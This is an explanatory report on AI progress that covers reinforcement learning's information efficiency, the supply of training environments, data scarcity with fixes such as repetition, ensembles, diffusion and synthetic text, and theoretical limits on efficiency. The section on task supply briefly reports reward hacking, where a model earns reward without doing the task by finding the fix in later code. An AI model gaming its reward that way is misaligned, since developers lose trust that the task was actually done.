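The pace peaked when reasoning models arrived, then held at about twice its old level for 21 months. The individual scores are rough, especially the early ones, and the last one comes from a later edition of the index. But if the boost had already passed, the last two rows would show a slower pace.

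The timing is slight evidence against the idea that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI dates its start to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. On METR's time horizon measure, it starts in October 2024, which fits better, but progress sped up by only 40%.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared progress at OpenAI and Anthropic in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, which many people attribute to AI agents helping with research. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, each company's pace doubled once, and the overall frontier has not sped up twice. Each company's progress was roughly steady after its speedup, which is good evidence that the faster pace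 can last for a while, but no evidence that it will keep increasing.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord thinks reinforcement learning is a poor way to turn compute into ability. He gives one reason in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, every token gives the model something to learn from, at most about 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. The result carries

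information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the model's success rate. That is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for the hardest ones in use, the figure is a hundred times lower again.

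Ord notes that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that nobody knows how much it actually learns. Partial credit would give more information per attempt, and a single bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty web comment. He suspects that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of improvement more than its depth, so that models improve greatly on the tasks developers choose and less on everything else.

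Ord's second argument comes from OpenAI's charts. Giving o1 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score on AIME, the mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times as much compute for thinking is equivalent to 100 times as much for pre-training, so Ord concludes that it would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the step from one GPT generation to the next.

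Companies could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning uses s times as much compute as pre-training, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s).

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Growth in total training compute from a tenfold increase |
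|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.8x |
| 100% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x |

In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to the third row. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which further gains would require much more compute. Epoch AI had reached a similar view in May. It expected the compute used for reinforcement learning to catch up with total training compute within about a year. Reinforcement learning compute would then be able to grow only as fast as the total, about 4x a year instead of 10x every few months.

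The table also shows how growth in compute can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. In the first row, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning hardly changes total compute, so any resulting improvement in the model looks like the effect of better algorithms. In the last row, the same increase counts almost entirely as compute. Some of the efficiency growth measured since 2024 may therefore be growth in compute that was too small to show up in the totals. That part would disappear from the estimates once increases in reinforcement learning counted mostly as compute, even if methods kept improving as before.

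Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer thinking is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning, but doubts the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 charts, and the slopes are based on only a few data points. Because the reinforcement learning cost so little, OpenAI also had little reason to make it efficient, so early returns may understate what a careful developer could get. The inference cost of reaching a given score also falls over time. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

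The reply is convincing about the number but less so about the arithmetic in the table. Even if the returns are several times better than Ord thinks, companies can't multiply reinforcement learning compute by a million again at little cost. Future gains will need better methods or much more money.

### Higher ceilings and faster climbs

Khatri and colleagues measured how much methods matter, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

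R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

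Some changes raised the ceiling, A. In one test, computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, because it removed small differences between the token probabilities calculated by the chips generating answers and those calculated by the chips training the model. A better training objective, larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised A. The larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the compute.

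Other changes mostly helped the model improve faster. One kept the chips busy by using some to generate new answers while others trained the model on earlier ones. Changing how the recipe scales and averages the rewards had a similar effect.

In a forecast of efficiency gains, a method that reaches the same ceiling with half the compute counts as a 2x gain. But there is no equivalent multiplier for a method that raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the old method would never reach 0.61 with any amount of compute.

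The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in practice. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then removed them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in more than 1,200 training runs, that the more efficient method depended on the compute budget. Training a second model to predict rewards, the older approach that DeepSeek dropped for R1, saved compute on small budgets. On large budgets, comparing answers within a group could match its performance with less compute.

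Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a training run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the run trained one model on a fixed set of problems, and a model that has learned what it can from those problems might still improve if trained on new ones. The S-curve describes how gains level off in a single run, so forecasters shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning as a whole will level off the same way.

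A plateau can also be hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a line that never levels off to two training runs, and found the fits almost indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone kept following the line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened.

### The supply of good tasks

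New problems can get a model improving again, so much depends on whether companies can get enough of them. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Developers now buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act, with tasks and an automatic grader. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with a request for a table of revenue by region. Another might be a code repository with a bug to fix, where the grader checks that all the tests pass.

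Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year, which would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if spent entirely on tasks. That budget is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026, so money is unlikely to be the first constraint.

Task quality is a more likely constraint. One founder called maintaining it while scaling "the number one bottleneck." The people interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, such as by finding the fix in a later version of the same code. Tasks also have to be hard without being impossible, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Several people wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. By Ord's measure, an attempt at a task with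 that minimum rate provides about a sixth of a bit of information, so models learn especially slowly from hard tasks. As the model improves, the developer discards tasks that have become easy and needs harder ones.

Demand was moving from mathematics to realistic software work and office tasks, and from short tasks to long ones. Longer tasks are more useful, but they make Ord's information problem worse. A model might get around this by learning on shorter tasks and then keeping going on longer ones. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models do this, and that they keep improving with far more thinking than they used on any single task in training.

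The other way to stretch a limited supply of tasks is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on others. The evidence for transfer is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse.

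Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the training taught the model new ways to reason or made it favour those it already had. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2. About 13% of its answers took an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though some of these might have appeared with more attempts. On many mathematics problems, the trained model did better than the original when each had one attempt, but solved fewer when each had 1,024. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, the trained model did better with both one attempt and many. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities from pre-training, its gains will eventually depend on better pre-training. But these models had 12 and 14 billion parameters and short training runs, so the results may not hold for models trained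 at the largest companies.

### Late 2026, and what would settle the question

The slowdown that Ord and Epoch AI thought possible had not appeared by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, slightly faster than OpenAI's pace between o1 and GPT-5. This is evidence that the boost did not end quickly, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was still producing gains. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's unusually small training budget to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model, and expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. Some of the latest gain therefore probably came from a larger training run. Lorica also reports that better prediction of unseen text has accompanied advances in reasoning and mathematics, which suggests that pre-training still contributes to progress.

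The effects of compute and better methods would be easier to separate if companies published what share of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. If that share levelled off, total budgets grew at their usual rate and the index still rose 14 or 15 points a year, better methods would be the likely cause. If the index's rise instead slowed towards 8 points a year soon after the share levelled off, that would suggest the boost had come from the cheap early growth in reinforcement learning compute.

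A fairer test of training efficiency would compare successive models limited to the same number of thinking tokens. Improvement that disappears under that limit comes from using more tokens per answer. To separate out the effect of pre-training, researchers could check whether models that predict text equally well keep getting more capable, as in the comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

Developers could also use each year's recipe to train the same base model on the same problems until performance levels off. A plateau that rises every year would support a lasting trend, but if newer recipes only reach the same plateau sooner, gains would soon end. Data also needs to be broken down into its components. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks, environments and recorded attempts separately because a single total did not predict which mix would work best.

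Testing Ord's prediction about breadth requires benchmarks that developers have not trained for. WeirdML is one, and its scores have risen steadily without accelerating, which is the best evidence for his prediction so far. If scores on WeirdML and in areas such as creative writing began to rise as fast as scores in mathematics and code, reinforcement learning would be improving models in general, and a shortage of checkable tasks would matter much less.

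## Can models learn more from limited data?

Pre-training needs new text, just as reinforcement learning needs new tasks. Under the Chinchilla approach, model size and data grow at the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute would train a model twice as large on twice as much text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) puts growth in pre-training compute at 4x a year and growth in web text at 1.03x. Once a developer has used all the text worth using, extra compute can only go into larger models or more passes over the same text. Data efficiency (how much ability a model gains from a fixed amount of training data) would then matter more than saving compute.

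Data efficiency and compute efficiency can conflict. A method that takes 100 times as much compute to learn twice as much from each page lowers compute efficiency, but it might be the best way left to improve the leading model.

### When the text could run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) first predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, and appears to be Epoch AI's latest projection.

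One estimate of the text available for training starts with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, at roughly 7,000 bytes of text a page and 4 bytes a token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. If 10% to 40% of web text is good enough for training, and repeating it can be as useful as having up to five times as much, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown 2.4x a year.

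The date moved because carefully filtered web text proved as useful as books and papers, and because repeating text did little harm. The date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. To make a model cheaper to run, they often train a smaller one on more text than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends. At 5 times that ratio, the text would run out in 2027, and at 100 times, it would have run out in 2025. Meta used about 10 times the ratio for Llama 3 70B.

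Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even after developers run out of new data, training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens could deliver gains equivalent to about 100x more compute before progress plateaus. Private messages and social media posts might postpone the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would violate users' privacy, and no single company holds them all.

### Repeating the text

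*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training for up to four passes (epochs) over the same text was almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. The study trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. The largest model's prediction error was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

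They described the falling value of repetition with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* came out at about 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

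That ceiling is probably too high for ordinary training. In this formula, more passes never hurt, but a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats directly, mostly on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass over the data was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

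Compared with fresh text, the extra error grew roughly in proportion to

(passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The penalty for repeating text stays about the same if the amount of text grows along with the model, but it becomes about twelve times as large if a developer makes the model ten times larger without adding new text. In a separate test on a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers who run out of text will face this larger penalty, so repetition may help them less than the older results suggest.

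### Spending compute to save data

The standard way to reduce overfitting during training is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step and so discourages memorisation. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduces overfitting by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues tested how far such methods can go when compute is unlimited. With 200 million tokens and the usual training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, performance kept improving as models grew. Matching the resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model with the usual recipe would have taken 2.09 times as much text.

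They got a larger gain from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. Each model seems to pick up different patterns in the text. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each raised the saving to 3.75x. The paper's headline figure of 5.17x is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The extrapolated saving stayed at about 5x as the text grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. That is encouraging, but a leading developer uses about 10,000 times more text than the largest amount tested.

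Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distilling it into a single model can avoid much of that. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

The extra training compute is harder to avoid. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text, and it read the text eight times, so training it took about 1,100 times as much compute as one pass by a model of the recommended size. If compute grew 5x a year and the supply of text did not grow, a developer would need more than four years to build up a compute surplus that large.

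Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5x data saving when they gave an existing model extra training on mathematics. They compared an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens with a single model trained on 73 billion. However, nearly 40% of the improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches, which they did not do for the single model trained on 73 billion. The 17.5x figure therefore partly reflects poor training settings for that model.

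Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and leaves compute unlimited, reversing the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Within a few weeks, by March 2026, an ensemble of ten 1.8-billion-parameter models matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues raised the saving to 12.9x in *q0* (2026). They saved many versions of a model during a few long training runs, trained each version to imitate the one before it, and learned how much weight to give each in the final average.

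Their method needed only 56 passes to match an ensemble that had taken 256, so it saved compute too. But going from 256 passes to 960 raised the data saving only from 12x to 12.9x. Even 256 passes by a model of this size take about 90,000 times as much compute as one pass by a model of the recommended size. All these results come from one model size and one small body of text, so they don't show whether the saving would hold at larger scale.

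### Diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden words, so it has different words to predict each time it trains on the same sentence.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 million to 100 million tokens. Repeated text remained nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 passes in the diffusion models, compared with four in the autoregressive ones. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) found that a billion-parameter diffusion model did about as well with 500 million tokens as an autoregressive one did with 1.5 billion. Diffusion's advantage appeared sooner in larger models, up to 8 billion parameters,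 and later when there was more text.

Later work suggests that the autoregressive models in these comparisons were badly tuned. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the test with 100 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model had an error of 3.60, against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the errors were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for autoregressive, which is roughly a tie because the method used can overstate a diffusion model's error. The result was similar at three model sizes, up to 664 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage to randomly dropping tokens, which also works in autoregressive models.

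Prabhudesai's team tried hiding tokens in autoregressive models and found no benefit, but they kept weight decay at its usual level. Xu and colleagues combined hidden tokens with higher weight decay. Hiding tokens then helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, and it reduced error more in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. The 3x gain from diffusion therefore overlaps with the gains from regularisation, so forecasters shouldn't multiply them.

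Diffusion models also need more training compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that they needed 3 to 12.8 times as much as autoregressive models to predict text equally well, and that the versions closest to ordinary left-to-right prediction needed the least. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which diffusion becomes the better choice grows in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power 2.17. Extending their formula to 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the range they tested, gives about 10³¹ FLOP, roughly 200 times what Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to use when the text runs out. Diffusion looks more useful where text is already scarce. Ni and colleagues consider 10 billion tokens a realistic amount for some programming languages, and their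 diffusion model beat its autoregressive counterpart when trained on that amount of Python code.

### Synthetic and rewritten text

Models can also write their own training data in large quantities. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, a failure known as model collapse. Synthetic data is safer in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers.

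For ordinary prose, rewriting existing pages works better than generating new ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 models, reports that a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone when there was plenty of data. Rewritten text alone was no faster than natural text, and mixtures with generated textbooks showed signs of model collapse. The models averaged roughly 100 chip-hours each, so most must have been small.

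A 5x to 10x speed-up doesn't mean that a developer needs 5 to 10 times less human text, because the model that does the rewriting was also trained on a great deal of human text, and some of what it learned may pass into the new versions. A developer whose own best model has already been trained on all the available text can't gain extra information this way. Kim and colleagues found that a model can still improve by training on the output of an equally large model trained on only the same text, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on extra human text, but they measured this at a very small scale.

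Recent progress already includes some of the gain from synthetic data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which tested rewritten text on models with up to 8 billion parameters, notes that several developers had already put substantial compute into producing such text. A forecaster who extends the recent rate of progress and then adds the full benefit of synthetic data would count part of that benefit twice.

| Method | Scale tested | Gain | Did it hold as scale rose? |
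|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens | Worth about 3.7x the text | Yes, but larger models on fixed text tolerate fewer passes |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | Up to 1.4 billion parameters and 1.6 billion tokens | 2.1x with one model, 3.75x with five | Yes, by extrapolation, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens |
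| Slowrun (Mandal and colleagues) | 1.8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 12.9x | Untested |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | Up to 8 billion parameters; 10 billion unique tokens | About 3x, but mostly matched by strong weight decay | Appears sooner in larger models, later with more text |
| Hidden tokens (Xu and colleagues) | Up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens | 1.3x | Larger reduction in error in larger models |
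| One-third rewritten text (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*) | Over 1,000 mostly small models | 5x to 10x faster training | Larger with more data |

### The comparison with children

A child hears on the order of 100 million words while growing up, or about 27,000 a day for ten years. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 trillion words, 120,000 times as many. This gap seems to support Byrnes's argument from the brain that a much better learning algorithm must exist.

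Children show that a physical system can learn to converse and reason after hearing very few words. But evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, which is a kind of training that the word count doesn't include. The genome is small, but it could store useful assumptions about the world as well as a learning algorithm.

Children also see, touch and experiment. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, a child who is awake 16 hours a day takes in about 6 billion tokens in ten years through sight alone, which reduces the gap from 120,000x to about 2,400x. The conversion is very rough, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the whole explanation. Children can also ask questions and choose what to pay attention to, while a model's developer chooses its pre-training data.

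Models and children also differ in their skills. A leading model can write code, discuss case law and translate between dozens of languages, and no child can do all of that. Much of the model's training text goes into this breadth, so a fair comparison would count only the text a model would need to match a child's abilities.

The Slowrun uses 100 million tokens of training data, which contain about as many words as a child hears. The best ensemble answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get 25%. Even with enormous amounts of compute, current methods don't learn as much as a child does from a similar number of words. That suggests room for improvement, but web pages are very different from a child's experience, and mathematical limits on learning from data may make part of the gap impossible to close. The comparison also doesn't show when researchers might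 close the rest.

### How large and how soon?

Under the Chinchilla rule, the compute a developer can use well grows with the square of the effective amount of data. A 2x gain in data efficiency therefore lets a developer use 4x more compute, a 5x gain 25x more, and a 10x gain 100x more. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, those gains would postpone a shortage of text by about 0.9, 2 and 2.9 years, respectively. To postpone it indefinitely, data efficiency would have to grow about 2.2x every year, and none of the experiments shows gains continuing at that pace.

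A gain of 2x to 5x at the largest scale seems a reasonable central guess for the methods known today. Strong weight decay gave about 2x with a single model, and ensembles gave nearly 4x before any extrapolation. The Slowrun's 10x or more is possible but would require a surplus of compute that no leading developer will have soon. The 300-trillion-token estimate already includes most of the benefit of repeating text, so repetition doesn't add to this range.

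The gains will probably arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s, since they depend on developers having more compute than they can use on the available text. If compute stopped growing before then, developers would have little use for them. Specialised fields with little text could benefit much earlier.

Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the data shortage, because companies will spend more on the problem as it becomes more pressing. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, are less certain, and expect small, specialised models to dominate unless developers find both new sources of data and algorithms that learn more from data. The Slowrun gives some reason to expect fast progress, since a small group found a tenfold saving in data within weeks in an area few people had worked on. It also suggests that the easiest gains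 may come quickly, after which each further improvement takes far more compute.

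## How far could efficiency rise before it meets a ceiling?

Nobody has proved the minimum compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability. Mathematicians have proved limits for some narrow problems, but forecasters estimating an overall limit have to rely on an analogy with the human brain and a lot of guesswork. Their estimates leave room for efficiency to rise by another 6 to 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

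### The brain as a benchmark

The usual starting point is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for Open Philanthropy that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up and becoming an expert takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek used about three times the compute of a human upbringing to train V3, and Meta used 38 times as much as an upbringing to train Llama 3.1 405B. Leading companies rarely publish compute figures for their newest models. If the largest training runs had grown 5x a year from Meta's in July 2024, they would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, or the compute of a thousand human upbringings.

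The estimate of the brain's computing speed could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Carlsmith considered values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, which means a brain performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP during an upbringing. If the top of that range is right, Meta's training run used less computation than a brain does while growing up.

The comparison is an analogy, but it shows that a physical system can learn to do research with about as much computation as a brain performs. Evolution did some of the learning beforehand, but that matters less for compute than it seems to, because evolution's search resembles the research that leads to an algorithm. A company does that research once and can then use the algorithm in every training run. A stronger objection to the comparison is that nobody knows how the brain learns, or whether today's chips could run its algorithm efficiently.

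AI could become more efficient than the human brain, because evolution had to work with slow signals, a small skull and a short life. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. They see no good reason for the limit to lie only slightly above human level. They don't estimate the limit, and assume only that the returns to research, r, fall to zero when efficiency reaches it.

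### Where the figure of 13 orders of magnitude comes from

The best-known estimate is from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note. They reached it in three steps:

1. They assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which put GPT-6's training compute at 10²⁹ FLOP.
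2. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much compute as a person to learn equally well. Matching the brain would therefore save five orders of magnitude.
3. They estimated that better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 12.

The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grew about seven orders of magnitude, or ten million-fold, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including gains from post-training. At the midpoint, better software alone could deliver almost two more gains of that size.

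The first step's figure of 10²⁹ FLOP now looks too high. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute, but growth of 5x a year implies about 10²⁷ FLOP. Using that estimate lowers the range to 7–15 and the midpoint to 11.

In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden start from a future AI, trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, that can do all AI research. They put the efficiency gap between that system and human learning at two to six orders of magnitude, then list seven ways to improve on the brain.

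| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| A better balance between network size and amount of data | 10x to 100,000x |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Better teaching material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3x to 10x |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
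| Direct communication between copies | 3x to 10x |

The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they lowered the upper end to 10. Adding the gap between the AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The first row has by far the widest range and is the hardest to believe. It applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain, counting each of roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each second of life as one data point. By that count, the brain is far too large for the amount it learns from. But DeepMind's formula from the Chinchilla study would then also imply that a network with about 250 million parameters, a sixth the size of GPT-2, could match the brain after training on eight times as much data, so the analogy probably doesn't hold. The other six rows multiply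 to between about 700x and 900 million x.

These six are guesses too. Davidson explained in a comment on the Forethought paper that he asked various people how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. He called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's range.

Gains this large would also have no precedent. The highest estimate of the efficiency gain in language models from 2012 to 2023 is about 22,000x, or a little over four orders of magnitude. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose work the Forethought paper discusses, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. But forecasters have set ceilings too low before, as Cotra probably did with her caps in Bio Anchors.

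### More ability or less compute?

Davidson and Houlden's range describes how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. Forecasters usually define algorithmic progress differently, as the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed ability. Davidson and Houlden think the limit on that fall could be much closer.

An extreme case shows why. If the compute needed to train their 10²⁸ FLOP system fell by 16 orders of magnitude, training would take 10¹² FLOP, about as much as V3 uses to process 14 tokens. No system could learn to do AI research from so little computation unless its programmers had already written most of the knowledge into it.

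The two limits are easy to confuse because, at today's level of efficiency, a discovery that reduces the compute needed to train an old model usually also improves the best model. Near the lower limit, it might become impossible to train an old model with any less compute, even though the best model could still improve a great deal.

Forecasters should therefore use a lower ceiling when estimating how cheaply others could reproduce a dangerous model than when forecasting progress at the frontier. Nobody has published a careful estimate of that lower ceiling.

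### What theory can prove

Landauer's limit caps the energy efficiency of chips that erase bits, because a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ of them. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times more than today's chips achieve. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. No comparable law is known for learning algorithms, but several mathematical results limit parts of the problem.

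**Unpredictable text.** Even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word, because writers often have several reasonable choices. Some error must therefore remain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 1.9 from a fitted curve, which is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 15%. Halving the rest of the error takes about 1,700 times as much compute, given the Transformer's exponent of 0.093.

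The inherent unpredictability of text limits how well a model can predict it, but not how efficiently a model can reach that limit. It doesn't cap ability either, since GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but differed greatly in what they could do. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for solving problems that none of the people who wrote its training text could solve.

A learner needs a minimum number of examples to identify a rule. In statistical learning theory, the capacity, d, of a set of possible rules is the largest number of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. To keep its error rate at or below ε whichever rule in the set is correct, a learner needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d/ε. If d is a billion and ε is 1%, that is on the order of 100 billion examples.

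A proof that a problem is hard to learn may apply to only one family of methods. Suppose each example consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, and its label records whether a fixed, hidden subset of them contains an odd number of yeses. There are about 10³⁰ possible subsets. For methods that learn only from averages over many examples, the work of finding the right one provably grows exponentially with the number of answers. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is roughly such a method. But a program that treats the examples as simultaneous equations can find the subset from little more than 100 of them.

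**Powerful predictors must be complex.** In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a short program with unlimited computing time and data could learn to predict every reasonably simple sequence of bits. The program has learned to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. This is because, for any predictor, there is a sequence in which every term is the opposite of what it predicts. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor.

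Legg's proof rules out a compact algorithm that can learn every sequence, but it doesn't show how much compute a particular ability takes. It is also compatible with Byrnes's hope for a simple brain-like algorithm, since people can't learn every sequence either. Legg also proved that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it impossible to prove how powerful a particular predictor is. Researchers might therefore build an algorithm close to the limit without being able to prove that it is close.

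Most of these results describe the worst case, in which a learner must cope with every rule in a set, including rules with no useful pattern and sequences designed to defeat it. Text written by people follows grammar, repeats familiar ideas and describes a world with its own regularities, so a learner can do well without preparing for every possibility. The Slowrun's 1.8-billion-parameter models could in principle fit far more rules than 100 million tokens can tell apart, but they still learned useful patterns from that much text. Deriving a tighter bound would require a good mathematical description of natural data, which nobody has.

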